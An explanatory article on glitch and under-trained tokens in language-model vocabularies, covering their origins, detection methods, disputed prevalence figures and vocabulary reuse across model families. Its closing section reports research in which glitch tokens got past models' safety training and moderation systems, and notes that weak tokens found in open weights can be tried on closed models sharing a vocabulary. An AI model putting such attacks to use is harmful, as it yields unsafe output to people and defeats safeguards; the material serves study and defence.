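OpenAI's models mishandled some tokens in their own vocabulary long before the Chinese spam in o200k. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were clustering the token embeddings of GPT models and finding the token nearest each cluster's center. The same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and they seemed unrelated to the clusters. A web search turned up little, so they asked ChatGPT. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report that over many attempts it reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". With most of the other strings, it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

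The GPT-3 model davinci-instruct-beta responded more erratically to the same request. It answered "I can't hear you", spelled out unrelated words letter by letter, or insulted the user. Some answers changed from one run to the next even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always outputs the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so rounding errors changed which one ranked first.

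They then prompted the model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. Automatic matching ruled out all but a few thousand, and a second pass with ChatGPT left 374. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". A merely confused token is usually part of a familiar word. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics".

People soon began to call such entries glitch tokens. The term covers any token that makes a model misbehave, whatever the cause. Glitch tokens and under-trained tokens overlap considerably but are not the same, and much of the disagreement about how common the problem is comes from confusing the two.

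The way models respond to " SolidGoldMagikarp" and its neighbors does look like the result of a lack of training. In the discussion under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, one reader asked ChatGPT to repeat "2+5=ertodd" and got "2+5=7". When asked to repeat a line about a "Mechdragon from New Orleans", it wrote "a person from New Orleans". The model seems to have filled the gap from context, as if the token carried almost no information.

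OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT by February 14, 2023, but in June, Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* showed that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

### A username without its comments

Readers of the original post traced several of these strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and davidjl123 are usernames from the forum's list of its most active members, and davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts there. Watkins and Rumbelow (2023) traced many of the other strings in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*. Some come from the software behind an online shop, ten from the game Kerbal Space Program, and a group from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three Japanese tokens are apparently in the vocabulary because of a part of that game sponsored by the ice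 cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

As a partial explanation for the missing training, Rumbelow and Watkins say that OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web content but curated the model's training text more heavily. For r/counting, a reader conjectured that the usernames were so frequent in the tokenizer corpus that BPE gave them their own tokens, and that OpenAI later filtered out comments without real text. Such a filter would likely have removed comments consisting of a single number, along with the usernames next to them.

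OpenAI released neither corpus, so this remains a conjecture, but it fits the best available substitute, OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. *Glitch Token Catalog* counted how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contain each GPT-2 token, and the rarest tokens overlap heavily with the known glitch tokens. The explanation is weaker for " petertodd" and " gmaxwell", which match the handles of two Bitcoin developers. One of them, Greg Maxwell, suggested that OpenAI had deliberately filtered out abusive comments about the pair. Other readers disputed this, and Watkins and Rumbelow conclude that nobody really knows.

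### Five ways to end up without training

A small difference in how developers clean the tokenizer corpus and the training data has the same effect as filtering. Land and Bartolo found that the tab and carriage return characters appear untrained in GPT-2, which suggests that OpenAI normalized its training text but does not normalize users' input in the same way. The Yi model from the Chinese company 01.AI has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as a backslash and an "n", so somebody probably lost the backslashes while preparing the tokenizer corpus. In StarCoder2, a single file of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect, produced tokens for Swiss German dialects such as "Ostschwizertütsch".

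Merge residue can form even when the two corpora are the same. In GPT-2, for example, " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090. If the shorter string occurs only inside the longer one, the pair " TheNitrome" and "Fan" is exactly as frequent as the pair BPE has just merged, so BPE merges it next. The full username then always becomes the longer token, and the shorter one never appears. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* uses such neighboring numbers as a clue to residue, and lists a count of 8 for "Nitrome" but 0 for both longer tokens. Land and Bartolo found similar leftovers in other languages, including " gepublic" from the Dutch "gepubliceerd" in Llama 2.

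Some bytes never occur in valid UTF-8 text. The first bits of a byte show its role. A byte that starts with 0 is a complete character, one that starts with 110, 1110 or 11110 begins a character of two, three or four bytes, and one that starts with 10 continues a character. Bytes 245 to 255 would begin characters that do not exist. Bytes 192 and 193 could only begin two-byte versions of characters that already fit into one byte, which UTF-8 forbids. A vocabulary with all 256 bytes therefore contains 13 tokens that never occur in valid text, and some developers include only the other 243.

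Leaving out too many bytes is worse, though. StarCoder2's vocabulary also lacks byte 241, which no currently assigned character needs but which anyone can put into a text. The tokenizer replaces it with the end-of-document token, so a stray byte in the input becomes a control token.

Other tokens are unreachable: the tokenizer never produces them from any text. To find them, Land and Bartolo decode each token to text, tokenize that text again, and check whether they get the same token back. The usual cause is a configuration mistake or a conflict between learned tokens and ones that developers added by hand. Cohere's Command R models contain more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens that are unreachable and clearly untrained. However, an unreachable token can still have been trained. The open model OLMo has over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, many of which appeared in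 its training data. Land and Bartolo trace this partly to a tokenizer software update that changed how it splits text.

Finally, developers deliberately leave some special tokens unused so they can assign them a meaning later. AI21's Jamba model has 1,542 of them. A token that looks unused may still have been trained, because programming guides and code repositories contain language models' special tokens as ordinary text. If the tokenizer converts that text into the actual special token, the model trains on it by accident.

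### Reading the signs in the weights

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't count how often each token appeared in training. Land and Bartolo instead look for signs of under-training in the model's embedding matrices. Their method first sets aside unreachable tokens and tokens that contain only part of a character, because neither kind can be tested with a normal text prompt. It then ranks the rest by how under-trained they appear and tests the top 2 percent on the model.

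The ranking relies on every training step pushing the output rows of tokens that never occur away from h, the last layer's vector. These rows all receive nearly the same pushes, because h is the same for every such token and the tokens' predicted probabilities are all tiny. The rows therefore end up pointing in a similar direction, away from the average h. If a token does occur, its row is also pulled towards h wherever that token is correct.

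To locate this direction, the investigator needs a few tokens that are certainly untrained, such as reserved tokens or the impossible bytes. If there are n of them, with output rows eⱼ, their mean is

u = (1/n) Σ eⱼ

and the score of any token i is the cosine distance between its row and that mean:

dᵢ = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near 0 means the row points in nearly the same direction as the untrained ones. Suppose rows had only two numbers and two reserved tokens had the rows (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so that u = (−2, 0). A suspicious token with the row (−3, 0.3) would have a distance of about 0.005, while an ordinary token with the row (1, 2) would have a distance of 1.45. The length of the row does not affect the distance.

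Land and Bartolo use this distance for models with tied embeddings. Readers of the SolidGoldMagikarp post pointed out that GPT-2's embeddings are tied, so its rows for the strange tokens came almost entirely from training the model not to write them. This helps to explain the odd clusters in GPT-2.

In models with separate input and output matrices, the length of a token's input row is a simpler sign, because weight decay shrinks the row if the token never appears in training. If each step removes 0.003 percent of the row's length, about 5 percent remains after 100,000 steps. Land and Bartolo therefore rank these models' tokens by input row length, shortest first, and need no list of known untrained tokens.

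This second method depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo was trained without it, so its input rows did not shrink and only the output rows gave a usable signal. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay was applied only to the weights used in a given step, so untrained rows stayed short but did not approach zero. The input and output matrices can also give different results for a token that appears only in inputs, such as a marker that opens a text, because the model is trained to process the token but never to predict it. Jamba's start marker was clearly present in training, yet the model gave it a probability of about one in a hundred million.

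More elaborate scores did not help much. All of Gemma's rows point in fairly similar directions, which might hide the untrained ones, so Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average row or removing the strongest common direction. In Gemma 2B, the plain distance led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, compared with 3,310 after subtracting the average row and 2,889 after removing the common direction. Other models showed no consistent improvement.

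### Testing the suspects

A suspicious row does not prove that the model mishandles the token, so the last step is a test of behavior. Land and Bartolo use three prompts that make it very easy to produce the token:

- a device that repeats its input, with 19 identical examples before the one the model has to complete
- a question about what the string means, after an example in which the answer begins by repeating the string
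- the string itself, many times in a row

The model generates three tokens for each prompt, and the investigator records the highest probability that the candidate token reaches at any of these positions in any prompt. If this maximum is below 1 percent, the token counts as confirmed as under-trained. The threshold is strict, since a candidate that reached 5 percent would not be confirmed, even though the model would almost always answer wrongly.

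Land and Bartolo could check their scores against real training data for OLMo v1.7, because its developers published the data. The scores tracked how often each token occurred in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens confirmed 175 of the 191, or 92 percent, with 2 percent of the tests. About one in six of those 993 tokens was confirmed, compared with about one in 3,000 of the rest.

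The method tests only 2 percent of a model's tokens. Between 5 and 50 percent of those suspects were usually confirmed as under-trained, which gives the estimate of 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. Some models fall outside that range. Jamba had only 6 confirmed tokens out of 1,280 tested, while Qwen1.5-32B had 2,450 out of 2,966, or 1.6 percent of its vocabulary. Qwen's true figure may well be higher, because 1.6 percent is close to the 2 percent maximum that the method can report.

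Outsiders can't see a closed model's weights, but they can still test likely tokens. Land and Bartolo asked closed models to reformat a list of "passwords" in Python code without changing them. All OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many tokens already known from open models with the same vocabulary. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Land and Bartolo guessed candidates from Claude 2's published tokenizer by looking for long tokens contained in even longer ones. Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which seems to have a different vocabulary.

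### Searching by uncertainty

Land and Bartolo's ranking works only where under-training leaves the expected signs. GlitchHunter instead searches for dense clusters of embeddings. It covered 182,517 tokens in seven models, and Miyashita describes it as the first comprehensive study of glitch tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids assumptions about the embeddings and searches for tokens that make the model's predictions uncertain.

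The prompt asks the model to repeat a string and already contains the start of the answer, up to the point where the token should appear. A model that can read the token should be almost sure of what comes next. Entropy measures how unsure it is:

H(t) = − Σ P(v) log P(v)

where P(v) is the probability of each possible next token v after a prompt that contains token t. If the model gives 98 percent to one token and 2 percent to another, the entropy is about 0.1. If it spreads its probability evenly over a hundred tokens, the entropy is 4.6.

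Computing this for the whole vocabulary would mean running the model on every token, which is what the method is meant to avoid. It starts from one token t₀, calculates the entropy there and its gradient, and uses them to estimate the entropy of the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings:

Ĥ(t) = H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (eₜ − eₜ₀)

This is a straight-line approximation, so it is reliable only for nearby embeddings. The program runs the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates, checks whether they are glitch tokens, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it with both this prompt and two others from earlier methods.

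In a 2024 preprint, Wu, Gao and colleagues tested this search on ten models. On average, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it selected were glitch tokens, as were 980 of the first 2,000. That was about 10 percent more than the best earlier method found in the same number of attempts. These figures measure how fast the search finds glitch tokens, not how many a vocabulary contains.

This method can also miss tokens, because a model can be wrong without being uncertain. ChatGPT gave the same answer, "distribute", for " SolidGoldMagikarp" over many attempts, and such a confident error has low entropy. The search might still reach such a token through its neighbors, but entropy would not guide it there. Like Land and Bartolo's ranking, the method also requires access to the model's weights, in this case to compute gradients.

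### One percent or twenty

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers. It tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models by asking each model to repeat the token exactly, spell it character by character, and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this definition, the share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.86 percent of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50 percent in Mistral-7B.

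In an appendix, Tang and colleagues count the tokens again using narrower definitions. The table compares the resulting shares with Land and Bartolo's for the closest models the two teams tested. The versions differ slightly (Llama 3 versus 3.1, and Mistral 7B v0.3 versus v0.2), and Land and Bartolo did not test Qwen3.8.

| Model | Land and Bartolo | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any of the three tasks |
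|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.43% | 9.15% | 12.93% | 17.17% |
| Llama 70B | 0.36% | 7.84% | 10.52% | 12.38% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.17% | 9.56% | 13.75% | 19.50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not tested | 6.80% | 9.55% | 11.86% |

The spelling and counting tasks are a poor guide to under-training, because a model receives a token's number and not its letters, so it can have trouble counting the letters even in a word that was common in its training data. Dropping these tasks removes 43 percent of the glitch tokens found in Qwen3.8-27B and 51 percent of those in Mistral-7B. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80 percent of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so failures must have something to do with the particular token. That may be true, but a token's letters can be hard to count simply because the token is long.

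Results from the two Llama models support this doubt. The models share a vocabulary, yet the 8B model has 6,148 more glitch tokens than the 70B model. Tokens that the models fail to repeat account for only 1,684 of the difference. Most of the rest probably reflects the larger model's better spelling and counting.

Even on repetition alone, Tang and colleagues' shares are 20 to 60 times as high as Land and Bartolo's. Land and Bartolo's decision to test only 2 percent of each vocabulary cannot explain much of this gap if OLMo is typical, since testing its whole vocabulary raised the number of confirmed tokens only from 175 to 191. A more likely reason is that Tang and colleagues' test is stricter. It requires the model's single most probable answer to match the token byte for byte. A model that writes "website" for "bsite" fails, as does one that gives the right token a probability of 40 percent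 and a wrong one 45 percent. Land and Bartolo would pass both models if the right token reached 1 percent in any of their prompts, which also give the model far more help. Tang and colleagues also include tokens that hold parts of characters, which Land and Bartolo leave out.

The low figure is therefore better read as a cautious count of severely under-trained tokens, and the high one as a count of tokens that a model handles unreliably. Many tokens in the second group are probably like the 241 "merely confused" ones of 2023. One of the glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues found in Qwen3.8-27B is "rastructure", which the tokenizer creates as an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure", so the model has seldom seen it alone. Such tokens can still cause errors in product names or program code, but they do not indicate spam or a filtering mistake in the tokenizer corpus.

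Reports of strange outputs from new models need the same care. Hruss's 2026 LessWrong post, *Opus 5 glitch text*, is about a phrase that is not a single vocabulary entry, so it isn't evidence of an under-trained token. Tang and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence of glitch tokens in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

Because BPE merges bytes, some tokens contain only part of a character. The euro sign, for example, consists of the bytes 226, 130 and 172. A vocabulary may well have one token for the first two bytes and another for the third. Neither token is readable text on its own. Land and Bartolo's method and GlitchMiner both exclude such tokens from their tests.

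These tokens can cause trouble even when they are common in training. Suppose that a model has often seen the first two bytes of the euro sign as one token, and byte 169 as another, in the second half of "é". Together they form 226, 130, 169, which is the sign for the Korean won. This text is valid, but the combination may never have appeared in training, and a search for under-trained tokens would not flag either token because both are common.

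*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines pairs of this kind. Its bigrams, or pairs of neighboring tokens, join incomplete tokens that rarely appear together in real text. Tang and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that a model can sometimes handle a text better when it is split differently from how the tokenizer would split it. If so, part of the weakness comes from the split itself, and more training text for each of the two tokens might not remove it.

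Incomplete tokens also let a model produce the first two bytes of a three-byte character without the third, which leaves bytes in the output that no program can display as text. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that byte-level tokenizers can't rule this out. Land and Bartolo see a barely explored trade-off in merging bytes, which encodes text in fewer tokens but leaves more untrained or unreadable fragments.

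## Reuse of one vocabulary across models and generations

The counts so far describe one model at a time, but many models share a vocabulary. In 2023, Microsoft still used GPT-2's 2019 vocabulary for Phi-2. Alibaba, Meta and Stability AI all built on cl100k, OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Running BPE again would have cost these companies little. By reusing OpenAI's vocabularies, they inherited the odd strings.

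### Why developers keep an old vocabulary

Developers who continue training an existing model get its tokenizer along with its weights. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists the tokenizer among five things a derivative model takes from its ancestor, since changing it means relearning the input layer. Adding tokens is easier, but it leaves the old ones in place. For example, Rakuten took a Mistral model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, added 16,000 tokens for Japanese and continued its pretraining. Land and Bartolo confirmed 66 under-trained tokens in the resulting model. One, " febbra", is also under-trained in Mistral 7B. Another is one of the added tokens, a fragment of Waseda University's Japanese name.

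Developers who train a model from scratch can build a new vocabulary, but an existing one comes with tested software. According to Land and Bartolo, configuration mistakes seem to be particularly common when developers manually add tokens to an existing vocabulary. Using a tokenizer unchanged avoids that risk. The software may also be fast. The release page for OpenAI's tokenizer library, *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), lists the library as three to six times as fast as a comparable open-source tokenizer.

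A shared vocabulary also makes models easier to compare. Suppose model A splits a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and needs 3.2 bits for each, while model B splits it into 200 tokens and needs 3.8 bits for each. B's loss is higher per token but lower for the whole text, at 760 bits compared with 800 for A. If both models had the same vocabulary, their developers could compare the loss per token directly. Customers benefit too, because a prompt keeps its length in tokens when they switch to a newer model.

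Distillation is another reason. Here a developer trains a small "student" model to match the predictions of a large "teacher". At each position in a text, the training minimizes

Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This only works directly if both models have the same list of tokens. A student with a different vocabulary can still train on text that the teacher has written, but that text contains much less information than the full set of probabilities.

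Speculative decoding, a way to generate text faster, has the same requirement. A small model proposes several tokens, and a large model checks them in one pass. The program accepts a proposed token v with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)), where p is now the large model's probability and q the small model's. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement based on the large model's probabilities. If it accepts each token with probability 0.8 and the small model proposes four at a time, one pass of the large model produces about 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The standard method compares p and q for the same token, so a company that wants to pair its models this way has good reason to give them one vocabulary.

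Many developers expect little benefit from a new tokenizer because models with different tokenizers often get similar benchmark scores. One possible explanation, cited by Alqahtani and colleagues, is that tokenizers represent over 90 percent of common words as single tokens, so they differ only on a small part of the text. Under-trained tokens are rare strings that would hardly affect benchmark scores, so a good score is weak evidence that a reused vocabulary is free of them.

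### The same vocabulary with different training data

Reuse also created a natural experiment, since some developers trained models on different data with the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo tested several groups of these models in 2024. The models are now old, but the comparison is still the clearest evidence of what happens when a vocabulary doesn't match the training data. The table shows how many of each model's most suspicious tokens Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained.

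| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed / tested | Share of tested tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 / 993 | 1.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 / 993 | 1.4% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 / 993 | 17.9% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 | 6.7% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 / 999 | 20.0% |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 / 999 | 10.3% |
| cl100k, slightly modified | StableLM2 12B | 138 / 1,997 | 6.9% |
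| cl100k, extended | Llama 3 8B | 556 / 2,540 | 21.9% |
| cl100k, extended | Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 / 2,966 | 82.6% |

The research group EleutherAI built the GPT-NeoX vocabulary from the Pile and then trained GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the same corpus. Both models have very few under-trained tokens. The Allen Institute for AI used the vocabulary for OLMo but trained on other data, and OLMo has more than ten times as many. (When they checked their ranking, Land and Bartolo gave a slightly lower count of 175 for OLMo's 993 most suspicious tokens.)

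Different data may not explain the whole gap, because the developers also applied weight decay differently. As a result, untrained input rows shrank almost to zero in OLMo v1.7 but not in the other two models. Land and Bartolo think the way weight decay is applied may affect how severe the problem becomes, but they know of no recent experiment that isolates this effect. Still, OLMo's published training data shows that its suspicious tokens were rare, so the mismatch is probably the main cause.

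The GPT-2 group needs more caution. Land and Bartolo attribute the higher counts in GPT-J and Phi-2 to training data further removed from the data behind the tokenizer. One sign of this is that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. However, GPT-J's vocabulary has 143 more entries than GPT-2's, and Phi-2's has 38 more. If all of these extra entries were confirmed tokens, they would account for the entire increase in both models. The method also ranked GPT-2's tokens by a different measure, because GPT-2 has tied embeddings and the other two models do not.

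Comparing the two vocabularies avoids part of this difficulty. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were both trained on the Pile, but GPT-J used OpenAI's vocabulary and GPT-NeoX used one built from the Pile itself. GPT-J has 200 confirmed tokens and GPT-NeoX has 10. Even without the 143 extra entries, GPT-J would have at least 57 confirmed tokens.

A change in the tokenizer's rules can also leave tokens unused, as happened with StableLM2. Stability AI kept the cl100k vocabulary but made the tokenizer split numbers into single digits, so the tokens for longer numbers went unused. A configuration error in one version of the software still allowed text to produce those tokens, although the model had not learned them. Stability AI fixed this by disabling that version.

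Qwen1.5 has by far the highest count in the table. Alibaba extended cl100k to more than 150,000 tokens, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that never occur in normal text. Land and Bartolo conclude that the models with the most under-trained tokens include those whose developers reuse a large outside vocabulary and train from scratch on different data.

### One odd string in four model families

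The cl100k vocabulary includes the token " ForCanBeConverted", which is probably the beginning of "ForCanBeConvertedToForeach", the name of a warning in a tool for C# programmers. Programmers can turn the warning off by writing its name in a comment. Land and Bartolo found that the token was under-trained in Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3, and they list it as a candidate under-trained token for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

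Several developers could have collected the same C# code independently, so a shared string does not prove that their tokenizers have a common origin. For Llama 3, however, the token numbers match too. *Are Llama 3 and GPT-4 tokenizers the same?*, a programmer's comparison, found that Llama 3's first 100,256 tokens appear to be identical to GPT-4's. Two separate corpora would almost certainly not produce the same list in the same order. For the other two families, Land and Bartolo report that Alibaba extended cl100k for Qwen and that Stability AI slightly modified it for StableLM2.

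*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds the same family by comparing ten vocabularies with the Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of tokens that two vocabularies share, divided by the number of different tokens in both together. Llama 3 contains the 100,256 cl100k tokens and about 28,000 others, so its similarity to cl100k should be about 0.78. The comparison also places OLMo 2 in this family. The Allen Institute had therefore replaced the GPT-NeoX vocabulary, but with one based on OpenAI's. OLMo 2 came out in November 2024, half a year after OpenAI had introduced o200k, so cl100k was still spreading after its own developer had begun to move on.

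Shared tokens can provide clues about closed models. A leak had suggested that Mistral built an early version of its "medium" model from Llama 2 70B. When Land and Bartolo prompted the "medium" model, it could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This is consistent with the leak but does not prove it, because two models can share a vocabulary without sharing weights.

Reusing a vocabulary helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker can use an open model's weights to find weak tokens, then try them on a closed model with the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo chose their test strings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. Defenders can use a list of these tokens to decide what to test or filter. Neither group can rely on the list completely, because which tokens fail depends on each model's training, as " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2 and GPT-J shows.

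### Model size and training under one vocabulary

More recent counts also show how much results can vary under one vocabulary. Tang and colleagues used three tests (repeating, spelling and counting), whose figures can be compared with each other but not with the 2024 counts. The last column contains only failures to repeat the token.

| Vocabulary | Model | Fails any test | Fails to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
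| Llama 3.1, 128,256 entries | 8B | 17.17% | 9.15% |
| Llama 3.1, 128,256 entries | 70B | 12.38% | 7.84% |
| Gemma 4, 262,144 entries | E4B | 18.42% | 8.95% |
| Gemma 4, 262,144 entries | 31B | 13.75% | 8.29% |
| Qwen, 248,320 entries | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.20% | 7.43% |
| Qwen, 248,320 entries | Qwen3.6-27B | 12.50% | 7.00% |
| Qwen, 248,320 entries | Qwen3.8-27B | 11.86% | 6.80% |

The larger Llama and Gemma models have clearly fewer glitch tokens than the smaller ones, but in both families most of the improvement comes from the spelling and counting tests. Gemma 4 31B, for example, has 12,242 fewer glitch tokens than the small E4B model, but only 1,724 fewer tokens that it fails to repeat.

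Land and Bartolo's 2024 results for severely under-trained tokens are less consistent. The larger model had fewer of them in Llama 3 (462 against 556), Gemma (800 against 3,161) and Command R (75 against 306), but more in Llama 2 (32 against 20) and GPT-2 (67 against 49). This inconsistency is not surprising, because a larger model still cannot learn a token that never occurs in its training data.

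The Qwen models suggest that training affects the number of glitch tokens independently of model size. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have the same vocabulary and about the same number of parameters, but the newer model has 1,589 fewer glitch tokens. Total parameter count can also be misleading. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and it does worse than both 27B models.

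*Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compares how models respond to repeated tokens. Its first experiment could not separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the model family, because eleven of its twelve models used the GPT-2 or GPT-NeoX vocabulary. A second experiment covered nineteen models with seven tokenizers, and models from the same family behaved more alike than models that shared only a tokenizer. A vocabulary seems to determine which strings can become under-trained tokens, but a model's behavior seems to depend more on its design and training than on its vocabulary.

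### OpenAI's vocabulary from GPT-4o to GPT-6

OpenAI has long reused vocabularies across models. GPT-3 used GPT-2's vocabulary, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared cl100k. The o200k vocabulary, which contains Chinese spam tokens, came with GPT-4o and was reused in later models. OpenAI's tiktoken library has a table that assigns a vocabulary to each model, and the copy at Gemfury's *tiktoken / model.py* assigns o200k to o1 and o3 as well as GPT-4o. Docs.rs' *tiktoken rs*, the documentation for an independent version of the library, also lists o200k for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-5 series.

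The open gpt-oss models use a variant of o200k called o200k_harmony. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as o200k with extra tokens for the chat format, 201,088 tokens in total. According to the changelog in Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026), another independent version, the merges are the same and only the special tokens differ, with 15 named ones and 1,075 placeholders. Together with the 199,998 ordinary tokens that *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) gives for gpt-oss, these add up to 201,088. OpenAI therefore changed the chat format but kept all of o200k's spam tokens.

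OpenAI's public documentation does not show whether GPT-6 still uses o200k. *Using GPT-6*, the guide for developers switching to the new models, does not mention the tokenizer. *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that different models can split the same text differently, but does not name GPT-6's vocabulary. Version 0.14.0 of tiktoken provides little evidence because it came out on August 17, 2026, before OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026).

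The migration guide does not mention a vocabulary change, which weakly suggests that OpenAI kept o200k. The guide covers details as small as cache settings, and a new vocabulary would change token counts and therefore what customers pay. Outsiders could test whether the vocabulary changed by submitting the same unusual strings for GPT-5 and GPT-6 to OpenAI's service for counting input tokens. If the counts differed by more than a constant amount for message formatting, the vocabulary must have changed. Identical counts for thousands of long spam phrases would be strong evidence that it had not.

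### Developers who changed course

Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic said the same input can take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as with Opus 4.6, depending on the type of content. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a prompt that used to take 100,000 tokens and cost 50 cents can cost up to 67.5 cents. At the top of that range, a context window of the same size holds only about 74 percent as much text as before.

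A customer's total bill need not rise by the same proportion. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, even with the new tokenizer, used tokens more efficiently at every effort level in an internal test where the model coded on its own. The test compares whole models, so it doesn't show that the tokenizer helped. Anthropic advises customers to measure the difference on their own traffic. A customer who mainly submits long documents and receives short answers has less to gain from efficient reasoning and may pay more.

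The only reason Anthropic gives is that the new tokenizer "improves how the model processes text". Higher token counts mean it splits at least some kinds of text into smaller pieces. Anthropic may have removed long and rare tokens, or changed how the tokenizer splits numbers or code. Either change could reduce the number of under-trained tokens, but the announcement doesn't mention them, so any safety motive is speculation.

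Alibaba, by contrast, enlarged its vocabulary. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* gives 151,643 tokens for Qwen3, whereas the Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 models that Tang and colleagues tested have 248,320 entries. The second figure may include reserved entries, so the number of ordinary tokens could have grown somewhat less. Alibaba probably wanted to encode more languages in fewer tokens, so that processing text would take less compute, but this is a guess. If it extended the old list again instead of building a new one, the vocabulary still contains the strings from cl100k.

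Meta has also enlarged its vocabulary, from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 200,000 in Llama 4. A larger vocabulary saves users tokens but gives a developer more rare entries to train, so neither Alibaba's choice nor Anthropic's is clearly safer.

Building a new vocabulary can remove known defects, as apparently happened between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3, but it can also introduce new ones. When OpenAI replaced cl100k with o200k, the change removed " ForCanBeConverted" but added the Chinese spam. Land and Bartolo also found a token in GPT-4o that seems to make the model produce its end-of-text marker.

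## Effects on safety behaviour, and repairs to a finished model

A new vocabulary can introduce new defects, so developers need to know how much harm bad tokens do in a finished model and whether they can still repair the model. The main experiments test glitch tokens in general, not only under-trained ones, and measure both ordinary mistakes and unsafe answers to harmful requests.

### Unsafe answers

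The highest figure comes from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at a security conference in August. Simple attacks with glitch tokens got past the safety training of many models, with an average unsafe rate of 96.36 percent. Editing the tokens' embeddings with a method called GlitchEdit reduced the rate to 2.87 percent. The attacks also worked on commercial models and on moderation systems, which screen text separately from the model. The researchers reported the problem to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

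*GlitchPatch*, published in October by a team with the same lead authors, reported a much lower rate. Tang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-70B 1,000 harmful requests each. Every request contained one token drawn at random from all of that model's glitch tokens. GPT-5.6-Terra judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators on 93 percent of a sample of 100. The models gave unsafe answers to 30.9, 22.1 and 17.3 percent of the requests, or 23.4 percent on average. Replacing the glitch tokens with better splits of the same text lowered the average to 6.1 percent.

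The October paper says it follows the August study and reproduces its findings, but 23.4 percent is only a quarter of 96.36 percent. The random draw probably explains part of the gap. Most tokens in such a draw are mild cases, such as word fragments that the model can't spell, whereas an attacker would pick tokens that work and could try again after a refusal. If each attempt succeeded 23.4 percent of the time, independently of the others, and a test counted a request as unsafe when any attempt succeeded, twelve attempts would bring the rate to 96 percent. Choosing tokens or repeating attempts could therefore produce a gap of this size, but so could different models, requests or rules for judging. The published averages don't show how much each contributed.

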